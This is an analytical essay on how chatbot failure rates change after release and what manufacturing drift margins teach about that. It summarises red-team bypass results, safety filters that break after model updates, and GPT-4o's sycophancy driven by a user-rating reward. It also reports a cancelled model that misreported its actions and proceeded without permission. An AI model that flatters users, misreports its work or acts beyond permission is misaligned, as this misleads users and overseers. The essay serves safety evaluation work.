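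The two results are statistically compatible, despite looking very different. If a bypass took 3,700 hours of effort on average, a system would have a 44 percent chance of surviving 3,000 hours. One bypass is also weak evidence for the average. If bypasses occurred independently, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 660 to 146,000 hours per bypass. "Two months without a bypass" means little unless one knows how many people were trying and how hard, since a popular chatbot could attract 3,000 hours of attempts in a day.

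Anthropic had also run an automated test with 10,000 generated attack prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The 4.4 percent is a failure rate for a fixed list of attacks, whereas participants in the public test could change their approach after every refusal. The public test was in some respects harsher than real use, because an automated grader quickly showed participants whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. On a real product, it could have updated them in response to attacks.

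Later models have undergone more testing, but the results are harder to interpret. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic and outside groups, including AISI, spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. A researcher still reported a bypass soon after release. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a review of recent usage had found no successful bypass that produced truly dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but it shows why a forecast has to define failure in advance, since a bypass that produces harmless text would count as a failure under some definitions and not others.

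AISI has found a universal bypass in every system it has tested. A developer planning for a year of use should therefore expect someone to find one, but when that will happen, how widely the bypass will spread and how much harm it will do are uncertain. Rerunning old attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, shows whether known methods have started working again, but not how soon a new one will appear.

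### Why a margin for independent failures is wrong

Everyone who copies a prompt relies on the same weakness, so the resulting failures are correlated. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the prompt in the example will spread and stay in use all year. The expected number of failures is then 20,000. If the developer treats turns as independent, the 95 percent limits are about 19,700 and 20,300. But the actual number will be either about 10,000 or about 30,000, both far outside that range. The true standard deviation is about 10,000, compared with 141 under independence.

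More traffic would not narrow the range relative to the total, as it does when failures are independent, because the uncertainty is about whether a single event happens. The thousandth use of the same prompt adds almost no information about whether such prompts will appear. A better forecast gives one figure for a year with a widely shared bypass, another for a year without one, and a probability for each.

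Assuming independence can also err in the other direction, by overstating the chance of at least one catastrophe. In the earlier example, where one catastrophe was expected in 100 million independent turns, that chance was 63 percent. Suppose instead that the only danger is a 1 percent chance that someone publishes a method that leads to 100 catastrophes. The expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one is only 1 percent, and if any happen that year, 100 will.

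Correlation between users' adaptations also makes gradual decay a poor model of how test results lose accuracy. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that confidence in old evidence fades as users adapt. They use an exponential curve, Conf₀ · e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀)), only as an illustration, and stress that real decay is often sudden. For example, a test result may be nearly as accurate in its fifth month as in its first, then become badly wrong in a day when a prompt spreads among users.

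### People who check less

Most users are not trying to make the model fail, but their habits change too. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic has also measured how supervision changes as users gain experience, in a study of millions of interactions described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to the summary on the website jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. The 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in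 January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

The rise in automatic approval may overstate how much users' trust grew. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reposts the study's text, points out that some people may just have been changing a default they never liked. The most experienced users are also the ones who chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

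When people check less, the failure rate as defined here may stay the same, because the model may give the same responses as before, but more of its failures do harm. If the example chatbot fails 10 times per 100,000 turns and users catch 80 percent of the failures, 2 get through. If users come to catch only 60 percent, 4 get through, and the harm doubles although the failure rate hasn't changed. A developer who wants to forecast harm therefore has to measure checking separately. Srivastava and Sah give the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation system for ten years and lose the independent judgement that the company first evaluated the system against.

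Trust surveys are a poor substitute for observing how people use a chatbot. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that earlier work had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Looking up a fact or asking for a second answer takes seconds, so some people may do it routinely, however much they trust the system. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures trust and reliance separately in an experiment, using a questionnaire for trust and whether people choose the chatbot's answer for reliance.

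### Longer conversations

People who come to rely on a chatbot may also talk to it for longer, which can change the failure rate. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly direct a person to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that a message that looks harmless on its own can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several.

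Suppose 90 percent of the example chatbot's turns come early in a conversation and fail 5 times per 100,000, while the other 10 percent come late and fail 55 times per 100,000. The overall rate is 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 55 = 10 per 100,000. If late turns grow to 30 percent of the total, the rate doubles to 20. The developer can calculate this change by reweighting the test results if the test included long conversations and recorded each turn's position. Failures within a long conversation are also correlated, because an unsafe answer stays in the model's context when it generates the next one.

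In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result is consistent with OpenAI's warning, because if very long conversations are a small part of traffic, a large increase in their failure rate barely affects the average. However, the people in those conversations may be among the most vulnerable users.

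OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent in real traffic. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, and safe-response performance improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These improvements cannot be converted into failures per 100,000 turns without the starting rates, and they do not show how the failure rate climbs from the tenth message to the two-hundredth. OpenAI is developing evaluations that simulate extended mental-health conversations, which could measure that increase.

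### People who learn to avoid weaknesses

Adaptation can also lower the failure rate. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing references may stop asking for them, or start pasting in the source text. Suppose requests for references make up 1 percent of turns and fail 500 times per 100,000, which accounts for half of the example's failures. If users replace three-quarters of these requests with other kinds, the overall rate falls from 10 to about 6.3 failures per 100,000 turns, even though the model has not changed.

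The Claude Code study offers some indirect evidence of this kind of learning. The rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among the most experienced. Digital Watch reports that experienced users stepped in when something seemed unusual. They may have replaced routine approval with more selective supervision, in which case the rise in automatic approval overstates the loss of oversight. The figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

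If the failure rate falls because users avoid a weakness, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has improved. New users have not learned what to avoid, so a burst of growth can bring the old failures back. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which a developer uses what it learns from existing users to draw conclusions about potential users, while both groups react to the system. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted and potential users do the opposite. A beta test with enthusiastic volunteers carries this risk if they quickly learn to work around faults that the wider public will keep running into.

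### The missing months

Few studies have followed chatbot users for long enough to show which of these effects is largest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work on how people relate to chatbots over time. In a three-week study with seven five-minute conversations, participants became less attracted to the chatbot and told it less about themselves, rather than growing more attached. The longest study reviewed followed 28 users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks. A four-week study of ChatGPT had no control group, so the changes in loneliness it found may have had other causes. Even with better methods, these studies would measure changes in people's feelings and habits, not how often the model fails.

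Usage data from companies cover longer periods but rarely follow individuals. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. The data show how the average session changed over those seven months, but include far too few sessions per person to show how a typical person learned. OpenAI's weekly failure rates don't isolate adaptation either, because the company adjusted its models while collecting the data.

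A developer could fill much of this gap with existing methods. The developer would keep a copy of the released model, follow the same group of users for a year, and replay their messages from each month with the original copy and the same grader. Any change in the replayed failure rate would then come from what users sent, since the model and the grading stayed the same. Comparing this group with people who joined later would help separate the effects of users' learning from those of new users arriving. The replay would still miss people's reactions to the copy's own answers, and the developer would have to store a year of private conversations, which many users might refuse to allow.

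## What does a model update do to earlier test results?

Replaying messages through a frozen copy of a model would isolate the effect of users' adaptation, but the model people use changes over time. By May 2025, about a year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model under the same name, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After each update, a developer has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

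### What can change under one name

The answer depends on which part of the system changed:

| What changes | What the earlier test still shows | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Little about failure rates, though the inputs and graders remain usable | Every behaviour |
| System instructions | How the model behaves under the old instructions | Every behaviour under the new ones |
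| Tools | Failure rates on requests that never involve the tool | Requests that do, and whether the model now uses the tool where it shouldn't |
| Retrieval data (documents the system looks up) | Failure rates on requests that need no look-up | Answers that draw on the new documents |
| Safety filters | Failure rates before filtering | What the new filter blocks and lets through |
| Serving software | Everything, if the model still receives the same text and settings | Whether it does |

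How much of the earlier evidence a developer can still use after changing a filter also depends on what they recorded. Suppose the example chatbot's model wrote 100 unsafe responses in the 100,000 test turns, and a filter caught 90 of them, leaving the 10 failures. A developer who kept all 100 responses can run the new filter on them and update the estimate, but one who kept only the final count has to repeat the test.

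*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI-controlled robots, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the whole system after changes to core behaviour. But it is hard to know in advance which changes are minor. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a wave of complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software and settings around its models:

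- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop on one of them. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a test run there would have found nothing wrong. These faults reduced the quality of coding work, but similar faults can make a system unsafe. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Engadget's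 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation that a code update had accidentally restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

Businesses that build on another company's model have less control over its updates. In *AI Assurance* (2026), Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months. They advise businesses to test the new model with the old instructions first, then change the instructions and test again, so that it is clear which change caused a new failure.

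### Regression tests and the drift statistic

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend running every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The fixed set allows a direct comparison with earlier versions. Badagi and colleagues would include requests that once caused failures, because a fix that worked with the old model may not work with the new one. The failure rate on such a set is not an estimate of the rate in real use, and developers may gradually tune their models to pass it. The fresh set covers what people ask now. The developer should run both the old and the new version on it, because otherwise a change in the requests could look like a change in the model.

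To compare versions *t* and *t* + 1, Abbas and colleagues use a drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome of request *x* under version *t*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The statistic cannot detect a change in an answer's content, because a correct answer and a dangerous one both count as answering. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well.

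Even if the only outcomes are "failed" and "did not fail", the drift statistic doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Suppose the chatbot's old version fails on 10 of the 100,000 test turns, and the new version handles those correctly but fails on 10 others. The drift statistic is 20 per 100,000, but the failure rate is unchanged, so a developer who compares only the failure rates will see no difference, even if the new failures are far more serious. The drift statistic would also be 20 per 100,000 if the new version repeated all the old failures and added 20 more, which would triple the failure rate to 30 per 100,000.

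The developer therefore needs separate counts of new failures and repairs, and can use McNemar's test, a standard method, to check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. With 10 of each, there is no evidence of a change in the rate. With 15 new failures and 5 repairs, the rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 percent of the time. So a test of 100,000 turns can only just detect a doubling.

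Language models also generate text partly at random, so outcomes can change even when the model does not. Suppose the original 10 failures came from 1,000 risky requests that each fail 1 percent of the time. If the developer reran the old version, it would again fail about 10 times, mostly on different requests, and the drift statistic would again be about 20 per 100,000. Running the old version twice shows how much of the apparent drift is due to chance.

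### Safety filters that depend on the old model

Some safety filters work on a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. An update to the model can change these numbers, and the filter may then stop working even though the filter itself is unchanged.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated how a model update affects a classifier trained before it. They used two small Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They then trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on 7,000 of the comments to tell toxic from harmless ones. To imitate an update, they added random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments, rescaled each embedding to its original length, and ran the old classifier on the result.

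The researchers measured performance by the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, which would be 50 percent for random guessing. The classifier started at 85 to 90 percent. Noise below a level of 0.01 reduced this by less than 5 percent, but above 0.02 the classifier did little better than guessing. They describe this as a threshold of 1 to 2 percent drift. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 percent, and it made 72 percent of its errors with high confidence, so a developer who monitored confidence alone could easily miss the failure. Detecting it would require testing the classifier on comments that people had already labelled as toxic or harmless.

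A broken filter could greatly raise the failure rate even if the model wrote no more unsafe responses than before. In the earlier example, the filter caught 90 of 100 unsafe responses. If it still blocked 1 percent of all responses but chose them at random, it would catch only one of the 100, and the failure rate would rise from 10 to 99 per 100,000 turns.

However, the threshold is less alarming than "1 to 2 percent" suggests, because the noise level applies to each number in the embedding separately, and the smaller model's embeddings contain 896 numbers. At a level of 0.02, the combined noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 times as long as the embedding and turns it by roughly 31 degrees, whereas the paper gives about 1 degree. At the lower end of the threshold, the noise turns the embedding by about 17 degrees.

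Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse when they shifted all the embeddings in the same direction, which is puzzling. Such a shift should change all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact, so this measure of performance should hardly change. They also found that the filter did worse with the instruction-tuned model, which had learned to follow requests, than with the base model. But one model had 4 billion parameters and the other 0.6 billion, so size could explain the difference.

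Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, and say the typical size of those changes is unknown. The experiment is a good reason to retest such filters whenever the weights change, but it cannot show how often an update breaks one. Filters that use only the finished text avoid this problem, but may still miss harmful responses that a new model words differently.

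### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed GPT-4o update shows how a regression can get through a full review. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

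The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing each change separately could not have ruled out the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the company's release evaluations tested for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger sample would not have helped, because none of the tests measured the behaviour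 that changed. A drift statistic based on types of outcome would also have missed the change, since both versions answered the same messages.

A faulty update can cause most of a year's failures even if it is live for only a few days. At an even rate of use, the example chatbot handles about 1.37 million turns in five days. If the update caused a new kind of failure in 1 percent of them, it would produce about 13,700 failures, more than the 10,000 that the original test predicted for the whole year.

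### How likely is a large increase within four updates?

The GPT-5 releases give a rough idea of how often failure rates jump. In the nine categories of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues followed across four models, 6 of the 27 changes from one model to the next were increases of at least a factor of two. If every update carried that same risk independently, the chance of at least one such increase in four updates would be, for any given category,

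1 − (21/27)⁴ = 0.63, or 63 percent.

An estimate based on six cases out of 27 is imprecise. The 95 percent limits on the underlying share are about 9 and 42 percent, so the chance of at least one doubling over four updates could be anywhere from 30 to 89 percent. As a partial check, 3 of the study's other 11 categories had rates that at least doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is a similar share.

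The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Under it, 53 percent of categories would be expected to see at least one doubling over the three updates in the data, and 4 of the 9 did (44 percent). Extremism and hate each doubled twice, while five categories never doubled. If some categories are consistently more prone to doubling than others, the average chance of at least one doubling over four updates is lower than independence implies. Using each category's own record as its risk gives about 40 percent. But six doublings scattered at random would fall into four or fewer categories 28 percent of the time, so the concentration may be a coincidence.

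The clearest evidence against independence is that the rates moved back and forth. Four at least doubled with GPT-5.1, then all four fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. A large increase may make a decrease more likely at the next update, because the developer fixes the fault or because the high figure was partly due to chance.

Some of the apparent change comes from small counts, especially for extremism, where GPT-5's rate may be based on little more than one or two cases. Without that category, 4 of 24 changes were doublings, and the chance of at least one doubling over four updates falls to 52 percent. Chance alone can also produce a doubling. If a developer ran two separate tests of 100,000 turns each on an unchanged model with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the second count would be at least twice the first about 8 percent of the time.

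These rates come from real use, where traffic and instructions changed along with the model, so the 63 percent is better read as the chance of a jump in the rate between one model's period of use and another's, whatever the cause. It does not apply to a small change in wording or to a developer with very different release practices.

### Updates that repair failures

Developers usually intend updates to improve a model, so its failure rate could fall over its lifetime. Almost half of the 27 changes in failure rate were decreases. But six rates at least doubled in a single release, while only two fell by half or more, and both of those falls followed a jump in the same category.

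The difference between categories matters more than the average. Suppose the example chatbot starts at 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and the original model and three updates each handle 25 million turns. The chatbot would fail about 6,400 times in the year if its failure rate changed like the rate for non-violent wrongdoing, which fell with every release, and about 23,300 times if it changed like the rate for hate.

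Developers can also refuse to release a version that performs worse. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model, which had been due out in October 2026. It had become less lazy, but it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pre-release testing caught the kind of regression that it had missed with GPT-4o.

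Rejecting versions that test badly makes the accepted ones look safer than they are. Suppose every candidate has a true failure rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, and the developer releases only those with 10 or fewer failures in a 100,000-turn test. The released versions would average 7.9 failures in their tests, because some passed by luck. A second test on new inputs, run only after the release decision, would remove this bias.

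The harm from a bad update also depends on how long the update stays in place. If an update doubles the example's failure rate and the developer reverses it after five days, it adds about 140 failures to the year's 10,000. With four evenly spaced updates, each version handles about 20 million turns, so a doubling that lasts until the next update adds 2,000.

Some faults last through several updates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, a growing tendency to mention goblins. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. Developers can pass such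 habits on by training later models on text that earlier ones wrote.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. Such an instruction leaves the tendency in the weights, so the habit could return if a later update removed the instruction.

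## How did manufacturing allow for drift after a short study?

A developer who expects new uses, new habits and several updates within a year may want to add a margin to the failure rate measured before release. Manufacturers have used such margins for decades. A car company approves a supplier's part after a trial run of a few hundred pieces, then buys it for years while tools wear, operators change and materials vary.

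Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, describe one such trial. A supplier made 300 output shafts for vehicles in batches of twelve and measured the first four in each batch, 100 in total. The diameter of one section, the pilot, had to be within 25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) of its target. All 100 passed, and the worst was 18 microns off.

If none of 100 parts fails, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, and car companies want at most a few failures per million. But the measurements also show how close each part came to the limit. If the measurements follow a normal curve, an engineer can estimate how many parts would fall outside the limits, even though none in the sample did. Jones and colleagues used a similar idea when they forecast rare chatbot failures from the riskiest queries in a test.

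### One part, four indices

A capability index is a ratio that compares the tolerance allowed for a part with the variation of the process that makes it. Four are in common use. USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, x̄ is the average measurement and σ is a standard deviation:

- Cp = (USL − LSL) ÷ 6σ_within
- Cpk = the smaller of (USL − x̄) and (x̄ − LSL), ÷ 3σ_within
- Pp = (USL − LSL) ÷ 6σ_overall
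- Ppk = the smaller of (USL − x̄) and (x̄ − LSL), ÷ 3σ_overall

When a process's output is normally distributed, 99.73 percent of it falls within three standard deviations of the average, a band six standard deviations wide. An index of 1 means this band just fits inside the tolerance.

Cp and Pp don't depend on where the average lies, while Cpk and Ppk use the distance from the average to the nearest limit. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an example with limits of 8 and 20 and a standard deviation of 2, which make Cp 1.0. The average is 16, above the midpoint of 14 and therefore closer to the upper limit, which lowers Cpk to 0.67.

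The C and P indices differ in which standard deviation they use. For the C indices, engineers estimate the variation within small batches. In the shaft trial, the largest and smallest of the four measurements in a batch differed by 9.76 microns on average. Dividing by 2.059, the standard conversion factor for groups of four, gives a standard deviation of 4.74. For the P indices, they take the ordinary standard deviation of all 100 measurements, which was 6.11. The average was 0.74 microns above target, so the upper limit was the nearest:

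| Index | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cp | 50 ÷ (6 × 4.74) | 1.76 |
| Cpk | (25 − 0.74) ÷ (3 × 4.74) | 1.71 |
| Pp | 50 ÷ (6 × 6.11) | 1.36 |
| Ppk | (25 − 0.74) ÷ (3 × 6.11) | 1.32 |

The average was almost on target, so Cp nearly equals Cpk and Pp nearly equals Ppk. The C and P indices differ because of variation between batches, which accounts for about 40 percent of the total variance. Assuming a normal distribution, within-batch variation alone would produce about 0.2 defective shafts per million, while the total variation would produce about 48, over 250 times as many.

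The choice of index could also affect whether the customer accepts the part. Under the American car industry's 1995 rules, QS-9000, a process that appeared stable in its trial run probably met requirements if its Ppk was above 1.67, and was substandard if it was below 1.33. The shaft's Cpk of 1.71 is above the higher threshold, but its Ppk of 1.32 is just below the lower one. Steiner and colleagues recommend always using Ppk, because the customer receives all the variation. To show what Cpk leaves out, they shifted three whole batches in the data closer to the overall average. Ppk rose from 1.32 to 1.48, while Cpk stayed at 1.71.

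### Statistical control

Both defect estimates assume that production will continue as it did in the trial. Engineers check this assumption with a control chart, which plots each batch's average against two limits. For batches of four, the limits here are 0.74 ± 3 × 4.74/√4, or about −6.4 and 7.9 microns. Twenty-four of the 25 batch averages fell between them. The fifteenth batch averaged 12.5 microns, so something other than chance variation had probably affected it.

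A process is in statistical control if its variation is stable enough for its past to predict its future. In practice, every point on the chart must lie within the limits and the points must show no pattern. SAS's *Assumptions and Terminology for Capability Indices*, a guide to statistical software, explains that the indices need this condition because without control there is no single distribution of measurements, so a probability calculated from one has no clear meaning. The shaft process failed this check, which undermines even the more cautious estimate of 48 defects per million. The trial contains only one event like the fault in the fifteenth batch, which is too few to tell whether the fault will recur or get worse. The estimate may be too high if it never recurs, or far too low if it recurs often or gets worse.

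In *Case Study*, a talk on drug manufacturing, Torbeck distinguishes between meeting specifications and being in statistical control. A process that does the first without the second "meets specifications for now". A process in statistical control can still fail specifications by making a steady share of bad parts, but the manufacturer can forecast how many there will be.

When a process is in control, the within-batch and overall standard deviations estimate the same quantity, so Cpk and Ppk should be close. A large gap between them suggests that the process is not in control and that a forecast based on either may be unreliable.

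A control chart can also mislead if the samples come from the wrong moments. Steiner and colleagues describe a cutting tool that wears down, steadily changing the size of the parts until somebody replaces the tool. An inspector who measures five parts just after each replacement will probably see a stable chart and a high index, even though parts made near the end of each tool's life fall outside the limits. The inspector has to sample throughout at least one full cycle to see how much the size varies.

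Tool wear is also a partial exception to the rule about control. The average keeps moving, so the process isn't in statistical control, but if operators always replace the tool early enough, every part may still be good. For such processes, Steiner and colleagues suggest calculating the index for each reporting period and checking whether it stays level. A series of similar values gives some confidence that the next will be similar. As with any stable process, this depends on nobody making a major change, such as installing a different machine.

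The car industry recently tightened its rules on this point. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced a joint manual by the American and German car industry associations, published on 1 July 2026. DQS, a company that certifies suppliers, says in *Release of AIAG VDA SPC Manual 1st Edition* that the manual requires suppliers to report Pp and Ppk instead of Cpk if the control chart shows an unusual cause of variation. The German association, VDA (2026), calls the manual non-mandatory, and DQS says each customer decides whether its suppliers have to follow it. Reporting Ppk for an unstable process is more honest because Ppk includes the differences between batches, but it still describes only parts that the supplier has already made.

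### Sampling error in the indices

Even a perfectly stable process gives a somewhat different index each time an engineer samples it. For *n* parts, NIST gives this approximate 95 percent interval:

Cpk ± 1.96 × √(1/(9*n*) + Cpk²/(2(*n* − 1)))

For a measured Cpk of 1.33 from 30 parts, the square root is about 0.185, so the interval runs from 0.97 to 1.69. Thirty was once a normal sample size. Stevenson (2009), in *Detecting the process' 1.5 sigma shift*, reports that Kane calculated Cp and Cpk from 30 units in the 1986 work that introduced them.

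The interval looks tolerable until one converts it into defects. This illustration does so for parts beyond the nearest limit, assuming a normal curve:

| Parts measured | 95% interval for a Cpk of 1.33 | Defects per million at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 to 1.69 | 1,850 to 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.13 to 1.53 | 336 to 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.27 to 1.39 | 71 to 15 |

With 30 parts, the two ends differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. NIST advises using at least 100 parts, as do Steiner and colleagues. Torbeck suggests comparing the lower confidence limit, rather than the measured value, with the requirement. To have 95 percent confidence that the true Cpk is at least 1.33, a supplier would then need to measure about 1.71 with 30 parts or 1.52 with 100. The margin is therefore larger when there is less evidence, but it covers only sampling error, not later changes in the process.

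The same formula gives an interval of about 1.13 to 1.51 for the shaft's Ppk of 1.32, so the trial could not show whether the true value was above the threshold of 1.33. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes independent measurements, but shafts from the same batch resembled one another.

These defect rates also depend heavily on the assumption of a normal curve. Steiner and colleagues point out that two processes can have the same index but different shares of bad parts if one has a lopsided distribution. A sample of 100 parts can show obvious lopsidedness, but it contains almost no information about the shape of the curve five standard deviations from the average, where an estimate of 0.2 defects per million comes from.

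### Motorola's allowance for drift

Engineers were leaving room for drift long before Motorola's programme. Stevenson cites a 1970 recommendation by the quality experts Juran and Gryna that a process should take up 67 percent of the tolerance on new machines (a Cp of 1.5) and 75 percent on older ones (a Cp of 1.33). Many businesses later adopted a minimum Cpk of 1.33 to allow for shifts and drifts. At 1.33, the nearest tolerance limit is four standard deviations from the average, compared with three at an index of 1.

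QS-9000 in effect required more of a short study than of regular production. A trial run needed a Ppk above 1.67 for routine approval, while ongoing production needed a Cpk of only 1.33. The difference is about one standard deviation of extra distance between the process mean and the nearest specification limit.

At the electronics company Motorola, the usual design margin was 25 percent, which put the specification limits four standard deviations from the target. John Ramberg, an engineering professor writing in Quality Digest, recounts that Bill Smith, a reliability engineer there, noticed that systems failed much more often than the final product tests had predicted. Smith suggested that products were becoming more complex, which gave them more opportunities to fail, and that process averages were drifting from their targets. He estimated the drift at 1.5 standard deviations.

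Mikel Harry, another Motorola engineer, worked with Smith on what became the Six Sigma programme. A first-person account on iSixSigma, evidently by Harry, describes Smith's reasoning in the mid-1980s. Engineers normally considered it sufficient to have the limits four sigma from the target, where sigma is the short-term standard deviation. But if the average suddenly moved by 1.5 sigma, the nearest limit would be only 2.5 sigma away. Smith therefore wanted a 50 percent margin, which put the limits six sigma from the target. Smith (1993), in *Six-sigma design (quality control)*, says that Motorola required this of its designers from 1987. The choice of 1.5 sigma for the shift has been in dispute ever since.

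This example shows why the two causes were so damaging together. Suppose a product has 1,000 critical features, each with limits at four sigma, and defects occur independently. While every process is centred, each feature is defective 63 times per million, and about 94 percent of products have no defects. If every average shifts by 1.5 sigma, the rate per feature rises to 6,210 per million, and only 0.2 percent of products have no defects. With limits at six sigma, 99.7 percent would still have no defects after the same shift.

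A designer could obtain the wider margin by making the product tolerate larger deviations, which moves the limits outwards, or a factory could obtain it by reducing the variation of its process, which makes each sigma smaller. The allowance was therefore originally a requirement to improve the product or the process, as well as a correction to a forecast.

Ppk includes only the drift that occurred while the engineers were measuring, whereas Motorola's 1.5 sigma was an assumption about drift that might not have appeared in a short study. The shaft's nearest limit was 5.12 within-batch standard deviations away but only 3.97 overall standard deviations away, so differences between batches reduced the margin by 1.15 sigma during the trial. A manufacturer who starts with an overall standard deviation from a long record and then subtracts another 1.5 sigma may be counting some of the same drift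 twice.

### The arithmetic of the shift

Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a normal curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. If the limits are *k* sigma either side of a centred process, the share of defective parts is

2 × [1 − Φ(*k*)]

For *k* = 6, each side contributes about one part per billion, which makes two per billion in total. Now move the average 1.5 sigma towards the upper limit. The upper limit is then 4.5 sigma away and the lower one 7.5, so the share becomes

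[1 − Φ(4.5)] + [1 − Φ(7.5)]

The first term is 3.4 per million. The second is about 0.03 per trillion, small enough to ignore. The well-known figure of 3.4 defects per million comes from this calculation.

Motorola's *Statistical Process Control*, a page from one of the company's component data books, gives both rates for several limits. The multipliers in the last column follow from them, using more exact values for the smallest rates:

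| Limits | Defects per million, centred | After a 1.5-sigma shift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 2,700 | 66,810 | 25 |
| 4 sigma | 63 | 6,210 | 98 |
| 5 sigma | 0.57 | 233 | 406 |
| 6 sigma | 0.002 | 3.4 | 1,722 |

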